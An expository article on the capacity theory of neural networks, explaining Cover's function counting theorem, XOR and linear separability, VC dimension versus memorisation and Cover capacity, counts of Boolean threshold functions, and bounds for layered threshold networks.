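# Linear dichotomy capacity of neural networks: which labellings a network can realise and how many points it can store

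## Two questions about a network, and the terms needed to ask them

A neural network with a yes-or-no output splits any set of inputs into two groups. The split depends on the network's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Capacity theory studies which splits a network of a given size and shape can produce with some choice of weights, and how large the set of inputs can grow before some splits become impossible. In *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), a report for the US Air Force, Thomas Cover counted the splits that the simplest network, a single unit, can produce. Mathematicians have since studied the same questions for networks with many layers, and some of the answers date only from 2026.

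Statisticians use the answers to bound how much worse a trained network can do on new inputs than on its training examples. Neuroscientists use them in models of memory, where one unit may represent one cell of the cerebellum. Published figures can look inconsistent because "capacity" has several definitions. For example, the capacity of the same two-input unit is given as 3 in one place and 6 in another, and both are correct.

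### Threshold units, hidden units and ReLUs

A threshold unit takes n numbers x₁, …, xₙ as inputs, multiplies each by its weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a fixed number t, the threshold:

output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ > t, and 0 otherwise.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed a unit of this kind in 1943 as a simplified nerve cell, and Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron included a rule for learning the weights from examples. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (Tyulmankov, 2024) traces this history. Many authors still call a threshold unit a "perceptron", and some use −1 instead of 0, which does not affect the counting.

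When the unit has two inputs, each pair of input values can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper, and the points whose weighted sum equals the threshold t form a straight line. The unit outputs 1 on one side of the line and 0 on the other. The weights set the line's tilt, and changing the threshold shifts it without changing the tilt. With three inputs the boundary is a plane, and with n inputs it is a hyperplane, a flat surface with n − 1 dimensions.

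A unit with n inputs therefore has n + 1 adjustable numbers, the n weights and the threshold. We can treat the threshold t as an ordinary weight by adding an input that always equals 1, giving it the weight −t, and comparing the total with zero. Geometrically, separating points in d dimensions is the same as separating them in d + 1 dimensions with a hyperplane through the origin (Reed and Marks, *Neural Smithing*, 1999). Some authors omit the threshold, so that every hyperplane must pass through the origin, which is why the same result appears with n in some papers and n + 1 in others. Most of the theory lets the weights be any real numbers, but computers store them with finite precision. For some networks the answer depends on the bit complexity, the number of binary digits needed to write down each weight.

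In a layered network, the inputs feed a row of units, whose outputs feed the next row, and so on up to an output unit. The rows between the inputs and the output unit are called hidden layers, and their units are hidden units. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Papers count layers differently, so it is clearer to give the number of hidden layers. The "three-layer" network in Arai's *Mapping abilities of three-layer neural networks* (1989) has one hidden layer, while the "3-layer" network in Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie's *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* (2018) has two.

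Modern networks mostly use a different hidden unit, the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output of a ReLU network varies continuously with the input, so getting a yes-or-no answer takes one more step, usually checking whether the output is above zero.

### The corners of a square

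A dichotomy, or labelling, of a set of points assigns each point to one of two classes, so N points have 2^N dichotomies. Swapping the two classes counts as a different dichotomy, a convention that Cover states explicitly and nearly everyone has kept.

Take two inputs that can each be −1 or 1. The possible input pairs are (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (1, 1), the corners of a square centred on the origin, and these four points have 16 dichotomies. A dichotomy is linearly separable if some hyperplane, here a line, has all the points of one class on one side and all the points of the other class on the other. Those are exactly the dichotomies that a threshold unit can realise. Sorting the 16 by the number of corners labelled 1 settles which they are:

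- No corner, or all four: 2 dichotomies. A line that misses the square does the job.
- One corner, or three: 8 dichotomies. A slanted line cuts off the odd corner. Two familiar logical functions are here, AND (only (1, 1) gets a 1) and OR (only (−1, −1) gets a 0).
- Two neighbouring corners: 4 dichotomies. A line parallel to a side splits the square down the middle.
- Two opposite corners: 2 dichotomies, and no line works for either.

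So a single unit realises 14 of the 16. The missing pair are XOR ("exclusive or"), which gives 1 when the two inputs differ, and its reverse, which gives 1 when they agree. Trying lines on paper makes this plausible, and a few inequalities prove it. Cruciani (2022), in *On the capacity of neural networks*, writes down what XOR demands at each corner. The two corners where the inputs agree must not exceed the threshold:

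−w₁ − w₂ ≤ t and w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding these gives 0 ≤ 2t, so t cannot be negative. The two corners where the inputs differ must exceed it:

−w₁ + w₂ > t and w₁ − w₂ > t.

Adding these gives 0 > 2t, so t must be negative. No threshold satisfies both. Geometrically, each class sits at the two ends of one diagonal of the square, and the diagonals cross at the centre. A line separating the classes would have one diagonal entirely on each side, so the centre would have to be on both sides. In general, if you stretch a rubber band around each class, a line can separate the classes only if the two enclosed regions have no point in common.

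A network with hidden units can compute XOR. One hidden unit computes OR and a second computes NAND, the negation of AND. When the inputs differ, both units output 1, and when the inputs agree, exactly one does. An output unit that adds the two results and applies a threshold of 1.5 therefore computes XOR. Two ReLU hidden units also work. One receives x₁ + x₂ and the other −(x₁ + x₂), so their outputs sum to |x₁ + x₂|, which is 2 where the inputs agree and 0 where they differ. The network of three threshold units has nine adjustable parameters, compared with three for a single unit, and can realise all 16 dichotomies of the square.

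Some labellings are impossible only because the points are specially arranged. If three points lie on one line, for example, no threshold unit can label the outer two 1 and the middle one 0. To exclude such cases, the theory usually assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that in n dimensions no n + 1 of them lie on one hyperplane. In the plane this means no three on a line, and in three-dimensional space no four on a plane. The corners of a square meet this condition. According to Cover, random points are in general position with probability 1 if every hyperplane has probability 0 of containing a point.

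The corners of a square are in general position, so alignment of the points does not explain why XOR is not linearly separable. The corners of a cube are not in general position, because each face has four of them on one plane. Binary inputs with three or more coordinates therefore need different counting methods from points in general position.

### Which functions, and how many labels

Two different questions are now possible about a network whose weights are free to vary.

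*Which functions can it compute?* The answer is the network's mapping capability, the set of functions or dichotomies it can realise as its weights vary. Reed and Marks call much the same thing representational capability. The natural way to measure this set is to count its members. When the inputs are binary, the count covers the whole input space. With two binary inputs, the four corners of the square are the only possible inputs, so each dichotomy of the corners is a complete function of two binary variables. A single unit can compute 14 of these functions.

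*How many points can a network store, whatever their labels?* This number is its memory capability. Friedland and Krell (2017), in *A Capacity Scaling Law for Artificial Neural Networks*, explain it with a setup they credit to the physicist David MacKay. A sender has a list of points with a random label for each, trains a threshold unit on them, and passes on only the weights. A receiver who already has the points runs each one through the unit to recover its label. The unit therefore stores the labels, not the points. The question is how long the list can be before the receiver starts getting labels wrong.

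The counting function links the two questions. It is the number of dichotomies of a given set of N points that the network can realise, which is at most 2^N. A network shatters the set if it can realise all 2^N. The single unit can realise only 14 of the 16 dichotomies of the square, so it does not shatter the square, but the XOR network does.

Both questions are about whether suitable weights exist. Reed and Marks warn that a training method may not find them even if they do, so any count made this way is an upper limit on what training can achieve.

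### Some set, every set, or half the labellings

"How many points can it store?" is still imprecise because it does not specify which points. Making it precise gives three measures that differ only in their quantifiers, the "some" and "every" in their definitions.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set of points that the network can shatter. The network needs to shatter only one set of that size. The VC dimension is used mainly in the theory of generalisation, where it limits how far performance on new data can fall short of performance on training data. Kowalczyk (1993), in *Counting function theorem for multi-layer networks*, suggests this is why it has attracted far more research than other measures of capacity. Being free to choose the points can make the VC dimension much larger. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026)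 gives the example of a sine wave whose only adjustable number is its frequency, which has infinite VC dimension because a fast enough wave can match any pattern of labels on carefully chosen points.

The freedom to choose the points is a drawback for anyone with a fixed dataset to store, and Friedland and Krell object to the VC dimension for this reason. Memorisation capacity is the largest N such that the network can shatter every admissible set of N points, not just some set. Yun and colleagues observe that memorisation capacity can never exceed VC dimension, since a network that shatters every set of a given size shatters at least one.

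Memorisation capacity depends on which sets of points are admissible. Yun and colleagues require only distinct points for their main results, but general position for some others. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) requires a minimum distance between points and a limit on their norm. For a single threshold unit with n inputs, the capacity is n + 1 if the points must be in general position. If they need only be distinct, the three points in a row are admissible, so the capacity is 2 for every n.

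Cover capacity, the third measure, does not require the network to realise every labelling. It is the number of random points at which the network can realise half of all dichotomies. Cover chose half because, for a unit with many inputs, the share of realisable dichotomies stays close to 1 until the number of points approaches the capacity, then drops steeply to nearly 0. A cutoff at 40% or 60% would therefore give almost the same answer. With two inputs the drop is gradual, and the choice of half is more of a convention. In *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities*, Cover (1965) found a capacity of two points per adjustable number, for single units and for a wider family of curved boundaries.

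For a threshold unit with two inputs and a threshold, the values are as follows.

| Measure | Which points | Which labellings | Largest N |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | some set of N points | all 2^N | 3 |
| Memorisation capacity | every set of N points in general position | all 2^N | 3 |
| Cover capacity | N random points | half of the 2^N | 6 |

The first two rows agree because a line can separate the corners of any triangle in all 8 ways, but no four points in the plane can be separated in all 16. For six points in general position, the unit realises exactly 32 of the 64 dichotomies. The 6 and the 14 both come from one counting formula, derived in the next section. The load, written α, is the number of stored points divided by the number of inputs or weights, so six points and three adjustable numbers give a load of 2.

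The pattern of 3, 3 and 6 is specific to the single unit. For one unit, all sets of N points in general position allow the same number of dichotomies, so a unit that can shatter one such set can shatter them all. Kowalczyk notes that this fails for a network with two inputs and two hidden units, where two sets of equal size, both in general position, can allow different numbers of dichotomies. Once it fails, VC dimension and memorisation capacity can differ. With enough inputs and hidden units, the Cover capacity is also smaller than the VC dimension, rather than twice as large. VC dimension and memorisation capacity partly agree again for deep ReLU networks. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that shattering one set of N points takes nearly as many parameters as memorising all sets of N points that meet some mild conditions.

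### Names in the literature

Authors do not use these names consistently, and a paper's title does not reliably show which question it answers. Arai writes of "mapping abilities" but studies storage, meaning how many hidden units a network needs to give arbitrary outputs to a list of input patterns. Baldi and Vershynin (2018), in *On Neuronal Capacity*, define capacity as the logarithm of the number of functions a network can implement, which is the mapping question, although the word "capacity" suggests storage. "Expressive power" can mean either. Yun and colleagues use "finite sample expressivity" for the ability to fit any labels on N points, and Vershynin (2020), in *Memory Capacity of Neural Networks with Threshold and ReLU Activations*, uses "memory capacity" for a similar ability. Friedland and Krell use "lossless memory dimension" for a quantity related to memorisation capacity and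 "MacKay dimension" for one related to Cover capacity. Tyulmankov calls Cover capacity the storage capacity of the perceptron. Other authors fix N and look for the smallest network that can store N points, as in *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026).

Confusing the two questions can lead to a large error. A single threshold unit with nine binary inputs has ten adjustable parameters and can compute 144,130,531,453,121,108 different functions, about 2^57. Storing arbitrary labels for N points requires at least 2^N functions, one for each labelling, so the function count gives an upper bound of 57 points. This is more than five times the unit's VC dimension, which is 10. For any eleven of the 512 possible inputs, the unit cannot realise at least one of the 2,048 labellings. Many of its functions agree on those eleven inputs and differ only on others.

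## Counting the labellings a single threshold unit can produce

The 14 of 16 dichotomies for the corners of a square and the 32 of 64 for six points are two values of one formula, the function counting theorem. For N points in general position, the number of dichotomies that a threshold unit can realise is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

Here d is the number of adjustable weights, including the threshold, so a unit with two inputs and a threshold has d = 3. (m choose k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of m, and it equals 0 when k is larger than m.

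The formula does not depend on the positions of the points. Five points at the corners of a pentagon have 22 linearly separable dichotomies, and so do the four corners of a quadrilateral with a fifth point inside, although the two sets of dichotomies differ.

### Regions and hemispheres

The nineteenth-century Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli found the formula long before anyone had proposed an artificial neuron. He was counting the regions into which N hyperplanes through the origin divide d-dimensional space. The same count applies to a threshold unit if its d weights are treated as the coordinates of a point in a "weight space". Each input then defines a hyperplane, made up of the weight settings for which the input's weighted sum is exactly zero. The unit gives that input a 1 on one side of the hyperplane and a 0 on the other. Two weight settings give all N inputs the same labels exactly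 when they lie in the same region, so the number of dichotomies equals the number of regions. With d = 2, for example, N lines through the origin cut the plane into 2N wedges, so C(N, 2) = 2N.

In 1962 J. G. Wendel reached the same numbers by calculating the probability that N random points on the surface of a sphere in d dimensions all lie in some hemisphere. The probability is C(N, d)/2^N, which for an ordinary sphere (d = 3) is 7/8 for four points and 1/2 for six. The points all lie in a hemisphere when some plane through the centre has every point on one side, and moving a point to the opposite side of the sphere has the same effect as swapping its label. Placing the points at random is therefore equivalent to labelling them at random.

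Winder, in a 1962 Princeton thesis, and several engineers at about the same time applied the theorem to linearly separable sets. Cover credits them in the 1964 report and adds a proof that works directly with the points. The report also contains most of the material in the rest of this section, including the capacity of two points per weight, the extension to curved boundaries and the treatment of new points. The 1965 journal paper, which most later authors cite, made these results widely known.

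### Adding one point at a time

A unit with two inputs and a threshold can produce all 8 dichotomies of three points at the corners of a triangle. If a fourth point is added inside the triangle, each of these extends to at least one dichotomy of all four points that the unit can produce, because any line that separates the corners correctly also puts the new point on one side or the other.

If one corner has a different label from the other two, a line through the inner point can separate that corner from them, and shifting the line slightly gives the inner point either label. So 6 of the 8 old dichotomies each lead to two new ones. In the other 2, all three corners share a label, and the inner point has to share it too. The total is 6 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 14. A fourth point outside the triangle restricts a different pair of dichotomies, and the total is again 14.

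*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a compact version of the general proof, which follows the same pattern. All hyperplanes in it pass through the origin of a d-dimensional space, because the threshold is one of the d weights. General position then means that any d of the points, taken as vectors, are linearly independent.

1. Suppose N points have C(N, d) realisable dichotomies, and add a new point x. Each old dichotomy extends to the new point in at least one way.
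2. An old dichotomy extends in both ways exactly when some hyperplane realises it and passes through x. If there is such a hyperplane, a tiny tilt puts x on either side without moving any old point across. For the converse, suppose two weight settings u and v agree on all the old points but put x on opposite sides. Change the weights gradually from u to v along a straight line. Every mixture on the way still labels the old points correctly, because a mixture of two positive sums is positive and a mixture of two negative sums is negative. The weighted sum for x changes sign along the way, so at some moment it is zero, and at that moment the hyperplane passes through x.
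3. Hyperplanes through x realise exactly C(N, d−1) dichotomies of the old points. Requiring the weighted sum for x to be zero uses up one degree of freedom and leaves d − 1. Geometrically, this amounts to looking along the direction of x, so that x shrinks to the origin and the other points drop into a space with one dimension fewer.

The dichotomies that extend in both ways count twice and the rest count once, so

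C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1).

A single point has 2 dichotomies if there is at least one weight, and none if there are no weights. Going from N points back to one takes N − 1 steps, each of which either keeps d or lowers it by 1. Exactly (N−1 choose k) routes lower d k times, and each contributes 2 if k is at most d − 1 and nothing otherwise. Adding up these contributions gives the formula.

In the table, each entry from the second row and second column onwards is the sum of the entry above it and the entry above and to the left.

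| Points N | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | All dichotomies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 22 | 30 | 32 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 32 | 52 | 64 |
| 7 | 2 | 14 | 44 | 84 | 128 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 | 58 | 128 | 256 |

The column d = 3 is for the unit with two inputs and a threshold. A unit can realise every dichotomy of up to d points. Beyond that, the number it can realise grows only about as fast as N to the power d − 1, while the total number of dichotomies doubles with each added point. For eight points, the two-input unit can realise 58 of the 256 dichotomies, or 23%. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) proves that the formula still gives an upper limit when the points are not in general position.

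### Half of all dichotomies at two points per weight

Dividing C(N, d) by 2^N gives the share of dichotomies that the unit can realise, which equals the probability that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads.

For N = 2d points, the fraction of dichotomies the unit can realise is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in 2d − 1 fair coin tosses. Heads and tails add up to 2d − 1, so exactly one of them comes up fewer than d times. By symmetry, each is equally likely to be that one, so the probability is 1/2 and the unit can realise exactly half of all dichotomies of 2d points. The Cover capacity is therefore 2d, or two points per weight. For example, with d = 3 the unit can realise 32 of the 64 dichotomies of six points.

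The coin tosses also explain why the drop gets steeper as d grows. With d = 100 and 180 points there are 179 tosses, which give 89.5 heads on average with a standard deviation of about 7, so the probability of fewer than 100 heads is 93%. With 220 points the average is 109.5 heads, and the probability falls to 9%. The capacity grows in proportion to d, but the width of the drop grows only with the square root of d, so the drop becomes narrower relative to the capacity.

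| Weights d | Share realisable at 1.8d points | At 2d points | At 2.2d points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 50% | 33% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.999% | 50% | about 0.001% |

*Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes how the curve becomes a step in the limit of very large d. The unit can realise nearly every dichotomy when the number of points is any fixed percentage below 2d, and almost none when it is any fixed percentage above. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) expresses the same result as a critical load of α = 2. Physicists later got the same value by measuring the volume of weights that fit random points.

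### Storing random patterns until one fails

The capacity discussed so far is for a fixed number of points with a randomly chosen labelling. Cover also considered patterns that arrive one at a time with random labels, and asked how many the unit can store before no setting of the weights fits them all.

The probability that the first n patterns are separable equals the probability that n − 1 tosses of a fair coin give fewer than d heads, which is the probability that the d-th head comes on toss n or later. The number of patterns stored before the first failure therefore has the same distribution as the number of tosses needed to get d heads. The mean and median of this distribution are both 2d.

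The standard deviation is √(2d), about 14 patterns when d = 100, so in about two runs in three the unit stores between 186 and 214 patterns. For the two-input unit, the spread is wide compared with the average of 6. One run in eight stops because the unit cannot fit the fourth pattern, leaving it with three, the smallest number possible.

Engineers' experiments training threshold units on random patterns motivated Cover's work. One of the engineers, Koford, had conjectured from the results that a unit could store, on average, twice as many random patterns as it has weights, and Cover's theorem proved this. In algebraic form, the result is that a random system of 2d linear inequalities in d unknowns has a solution with probability 1/2.

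### Curved boundaries

The theorem covers many curved boundaries as well as the flat ones a threshold unit draws, because it only requires the boundary's equation to be linear in its weights. The equation can depend on the inputs in any way.

A circle in the plane is a good example. Its equation has the form

w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃(x₁² + x₂²) = 0.

The equation contains squares of the inputs, but each weight only multiplies a number that can be computed from the input. If a threshold unit receives the four numbers 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁² + x₂² as inputs, its flat boundary in four dimensions becomes a circle in the plane, or a straight line if w₃ = 0. Cover calls such numbers measurements, and the machine-learning literature now calls them features. The count is C(N, d), where d is the number of features, as long as the feature vectors are in general position. For circles this means that no four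 of the points lie on one circle or one line.

General position therefore depends on the kind of boundary. The corners of a square are in general position for lines, but all four lie on one circle. The equation of that circle makes x₁² + x₂² a weighted sum of 1, x₁ and x₂ at each corner. For example, when the corners have coordinates −1 and 1, x₁² + x₂² equals 2 at all four. The unit already receives 1, x₁ and x₂, so adding x₁² + x₂² as a feature allows no new labellings of the corners. This is why a circle cannot separate the XOR labelling. Adding the product x₁x₂ as a feature makes it separable.

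A polynomial boundary has one weight per term, so a boundary of degree r in m inputs has (m+r choose r) weights. The table gives the numbers for 100 inputs.

| Boundary with 100 inputs | Weights d | Cover capacity 2d |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperplane | 101 | 202 |
| Sphere | 102 | 204 |
| Quadratic surface | 5,151 | 10,302 |
| Cubic surface | 176,851 | 353,702 |

Capacity depends on the number of independent weights, so a sphere, which has one more weight than a hyperplane, can store only two more points. Cover also showed that forcing the boundary to pass through k given points uses up k weights, which lowers the capacity to 2(d − k). The perceptron training rule carries over to features unchanged and, as Koford pointed out, finds a separating surface in a finite number of steps whenever one exists.

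The theorem also explains the common advice to move data into more dimensions before separating them. For a fixed number of points, the number of realisable dichotomies grows with d until all of them are realisable. Eight points in the plane have 256 dichotomies. Lines (d = 3) realise 58 of them, circles (d = 4) realise 128, and conic sections (d = 6) realise 240. With eight features, every dichotomy is realisable. In the coin picture, increasing d allows more heads in the same number of tosses.

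No single threshold can label the points −1, 0 and 1 on a line as 1, 0, 1, because the middle point's label differs from the other two. If each point gets a second coordinate equal to its square, the outer points rise to height 1, the middle one stays at 0, and a horizontal line at height 0.5 separates the two labels.

The extra dimensions have to come from a nonlinear map, because a linear map into a larger space leaves the points in a subspace of the original dimension and makes no new dichotomies realisable. Even a nonlinear map can fail in part of the input space. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) gives an extreme example, a map that sends every input in some region to zero and leaves all others unchanged. Points outside the region are as easy to separate as before, so the VC dimension stays the same. But a random point can fall inside the region,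 where its weighted sum is always zero and it gets no label. The paper's definition of capacity requires half of the dichotomies to be realisable for almost every choice of points, so the capacity is 0.

### When the class of a new point is left open

More weights make the training examples easier to fit, but also leave the unit more freedom in how it classifies other inputs. Cover calculated how many examples it takes to constrain the weights so much that only one answer to a new input remains possible. He found that, for random labels, the usual expectation that many examples will do this is misleading.

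Take N training points, a dichotomy of them that the unit can realise, and a new point y. Cover calls y ambiguous if one separating hyperplane gives y the label 1 and another gives it the label 0. Step 2 of the proof has already settled when this happens: some separating hyperplane must pass through y. That is the case for C(N, d−1) of the C(N, d) realisable dichotomies. If each realisable dichotomy is equally likely, the probability that y is ambiguous is

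C(N, d−1) / C(N, d).

For the two-input unit this is 6/8, or 75%, after three training points. It is 37.5% after six and 28% after eight.

For large units the probability depends only on the ratio N/d. It is close to 1 up to N = 2d and approaches 1/(N/d − 1) beyond that. This expression comes from the binomial coefficients in the formula for C(N, d). When N is more than 2d, the last coefficient in the sum is the largest, and each earlier one is close to 1/(N/d − 1) times the next. Going from C(N, d) to C(N, d−1) removes the last coefficient, which multiplies the total by about the same factor.

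So the training set needs three points per weight to determine the class of a new point half of the time, and eleven to determine it nine times in ten. The formula is accurate even for moderate sizes. With 100 weights, a new point is ambiguous with probability 89% after 200 examples and 49% after 300.

Those 300 examples are well above the unit's capacity. The chance that a random labelling of 300 points is separable with 100 weights is about 3 in a billion. Even if the unit does fit them, about half of new points could still receive either label. Cover pointed out that it takes far more points to determine the labels of new ones than to exceed the capacity.

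The result holds for random labels, which is close to a worst case. Real categories tend to form clusters, and training methods often place the boundary midway between the classes. Cover's report mentions both effects but leaves them out of the calculation. Reed and Marks note that two well-separated clusters are linearly separable however many points they contain. The training labels alone do not determine the class of an ambiguous point, but a good training method may still classify it correctly.

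*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends the calculation to points that lie on lower-dimensional pieces of the input space. If the training points all lie within one flat subspace and the new point lies outside it, the new point is ambiguous with probability 1, however many examples there are. The separating hyperplane can pivot until the new point is on its other side, without changing how it divides the subspace.

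### Allowing some errors

These counts all assume that the unit gets every label right. Many applications can tolerate a few mistakes, and allowing them might seem to raise the capacity enormously. If 10 labels out of 100 may be wrong, there are about 17 trillion ways to choose those 10, and the unit needs only one of them to work.

Venkatesh and Psaltis (1992), in *On Reliable Computation with Formal Neurons*, analysed two versions of the problem for a tolerated error rate ε between 0 and 1/2. In one version, chance decides where the errors may fall. Each point becomes a "don't care" point with probability 2ε, and the unit has to label only the others correctly. About half of the "don't care" points come out right by luck, which leaves an overall error rate of ε. The unit really stores only a fraction 1 − 2ε of the points, so the capacity rises from 2d to

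2d / (1 − 2ε).

At a tolerance of 10% that is 2.5 points per weight, and at 25% it is 4.

In the other version, the unit may make its mistakes on whichever points suit it best. The capacity is then at least as large, and Venkatesh and Psaltis derived an upper limit for it by comparing two exponential rates. The number of labellings that differ from the target on at most a fraction ε of the points grows exponentially with N. Beyond the capacity, the share of labellings that the unit can realise shrinks exponentially with N. Once the shrinking outpaces the growth, the unit almost certainly cannot realise any of the acceptable labellings. Written with the binary entropy H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), this happens when

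H(ε) + H(d/N) < 1.

Solving for N gives an upper limit of about 3 points per weight at a tolerance of 1% and about 8.3 at 10%. The true capacity at 10% therefore lies between 2.5 and 8.3 points per weight.

Venkatesh and Psaltis state that the upper limit never exceeds the random-error capacity by more than a factor of about 505, but their equation gives a factor of about 600 at a tolerance of ε = 49%, and the factor keeps growing as ε approaches 1/2. Tolerances this close to 1/2 have little practical use, since random guessing already gets half of the labels right. For any fixed tolerance below 1/2, the factor does not depend on d, so the capacity still grows in proportion to the number of weights.

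## Counting the functions a network can compute on binary inputs

The possible values of n binary inputs are the 2^n corners of an n-dimensional cube, which is a square when n = 2. Each labelling of all the corners is one function, so there are 2^(2^n) functions, which is 256 for three inputs and 65,536 for four.

The function counting theorem gives only an upper limit on the number of functions a single threshold unit can compute on binary inputs, because the corners of a cube are not in general position. With three inputs (eight corners, four weights including the bias), the formula gives 128, but the unit can compute only 104 functions.

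Twelve sets of four cube corners are coplanar: the six faces and six rectangles that each join two opposite edges. The unit cannot realise the XOR labelling on any of these sets. Moving one set's corners slightly out of plane would let the unit compute two more functions, so the twelve alignments together reduce the count by 24.

### From exact counts to a growth law

Nobody has found a formula for the exact count. Entry *A000609* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences lists the values up to nine inputs. The fourth column below is the base-2 logarithm of the count, which is the number of bits needed to give every function its own code.

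| Inputs n | Limit from Cover's formula | Exact count | Bits | n² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 3 | 128 | 104 | 6.7 | 9 |
| 4 | 3,882 | 1,882 | 10.9 | 16 |
| 5 | 412,736 | 94,572 | 16.5 | 25 |
| 6 | 151,223,522 | 15,028,134 | 23.8 | 36 |
| 7 | about 190 billion | 8,378,070,864 | 33.0 | 49 |
| 8 | about 820 trillion | 17,561,539,552,946 | 44.0 | 64 |
| 9 | about 12 quintillion | 144,130,531,453,121,108 | 57.0 | 81 |

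A rough argument explains the growth. We can shift and tilt any boundary between the corners until it rests on n of them, and n corners are normally enough to fix a hyperplane. Choosing n corners out of 2^n takes n bits per corner, or n² bits in total. The order of the corners does not matter, which saves log₂(n!) bits, roughly n log₂ n. Either side of the hyperplane can have the label 1, which doubles the count. The result is about

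2 × (2^n − 1 choose n),

the largest term in Cover's formula.

The argument overcounts when a hyperplane through n corners also passes through others, because several choices of corners then give the same hyperplane. This happens for 48 of the 56 sets of three corners in three dimensions, but it is rare in high dimensions. Three corners a, b and c form a rectangle with a fourth corner, a + b − c, unless a and b agree at some coordinate where c differs. For random corners, the probability of this is 1/4 at each coordinate, so the fourth corner exists with probability (3/4)^n. The expected number of such rectangles through three of n random corners is 3 × (n choose 3) × (3/4)^n, which is about 19 for nine inputs and 0.03 for fifty. The estimate is 85 times too large at nine inputs, but it should be good at fifty.

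The upper bound of n² bits dates from the 1960s. In *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions*, Irmatov (2020) lists the early lower bounds, including Muroga's 0.33n² bits and Yajima and Ibaraki's roughly n²/2. In 1989 Zuev proved that the number of bits divided by n² tends to 1. Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi then found that the count is n² − n log₂ n bits, with an error at most proportional to n, as Anthony (2026) recounts in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*.

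An error proportional to n in the exponent still leaves the count uncertain by an exponential factor. In 2020 Irmatov announced a proof that the ratio of the true count to 2 × (2^n − 1 choose n) tends to 1. Later that year, Jain, Sah and Sawhney reported in *Singularity of discrete random matrices* that experts had found unresolved issues in the proof, and that slightly modifying it would give impossibly good error terms.

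Irmatov (2024), in *On linear-combinatorial problems associated with subspaces spanned by {±1}-vectors*, explains that the estimate also follows if n − 1 random vectors in n dimensions, with entries of 1 and −1, almost never span another such vector. Kahn, Komlós and Szemerédi had already noted this link. In September 2026, *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (2026) proved this condition on spans. The same month, Hu, Song and Wu (2026), in *Sharp singularity asymptotics for discrete random matrices*, proved the other main claim of Irmatov's 2020 paper, that a random n × n matrix of such entries is singular with probability close to 2n²/2^n.

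### Many functions, few stored labels

For a unit with 100 inputs, the estimate gives about 2^9,476 functions, so specifying one of them takes about 9,476 bits. The same unit has 101 adjustable weights and a Cover capacity of 202 random labels, which amount to 202 bits, or about a 47th as many.

The extra bits describe where the boundary runs among the 2^100 corners. Anthony's paper studies the specification number of a threshold function, the smallest number of labelled examples that rule out every other threshold function. For AND with two inputs it is 3, because the labels of the other three corners force the label of (−1, −1). Averaged over all threshold functions of n inputs, it lies between n + 1 and 2n. With nine inputs, 13.9 of the 512 corners are enough on average. Each example carries a label worth one bit, but saying which corner it is takes n bits, and the total is therefore of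 order n². (The average hides extremes: the function that is always 0 needs all 2^n examples, since changing any single label gives another threshold function.)

Information about which corners matter is worth nothing in a storage task, where the receiver already has the points.

Computing all 2^9,476 functions also requires very precise weights. If each of the 101 weights has b bits, there are at most 2^(101b) settings, so b must be at least 94. With 16-bit weights, the unit can compute at most 2^1,616 functions, however it is trained.

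### Layered networks

Baldi and Vershynin (2019), in *The capacity of feedforward neural networks*, extended the count to networks of threshold units with any number of layers. Let the layers have n₁, n₂, …, n_L units, where n₁ is the number of inputs and every unit connects to all units in the next layer. Up to a constant factor, the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions is the sum, over k from 1 to L − 1, of

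min(n₁, …, nₖ) × nₖ × nₖ₊₁.

The product nₖ × nₖ₊₁ is the number of weights between two neighbouring layers. Each weight therefore contributes as many bits as there are units in the narrowest layer up to that point. Two networks with 100 inputs and about 10,000 weights show the effect:

| Layers | Weights | Contribution of each set of weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-1 | 10,100 | 1,000,000 + 10,000 | 1,010,000 |
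| 100-50-50-50-1 | 10,050 | 500,000 + 125,000 + 125,000 + 2,500 | 752,500 |

Baldi and Vershynin prove that these totals are upper limits, with a constant of 1, when every layer before the output has at least four units. If the narrowest layer before a unit has m units, at most 2^m different patterns can reach that unit. By Cover's formula, a unit with nₖ inputs can label 2^m patterns in at most 2^(m × nₖ) ways, which is m × nₖ bits. Adding these bits over all units gives the total.

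The lower limit is harder to establish, because different weights in the hidden layers can produce the same output. For networks with one hidden layer, Baldi and Vershynin solve this with a method they call multiplexing, which makes each hidden unit's function visible at the output. In the 100-100-1 network, for example, seven inputs can encode 128 addresses, enough for the 100 hidden units. Hidden unit i computes a threshold function of the other 93 inputs if the address is i, and outputs 0 otherwise. A single threshold unit can do this with large weights on the address inputs. The output unit computes OR, so when the address is i, the network outputs the value of hidden unit i's function.

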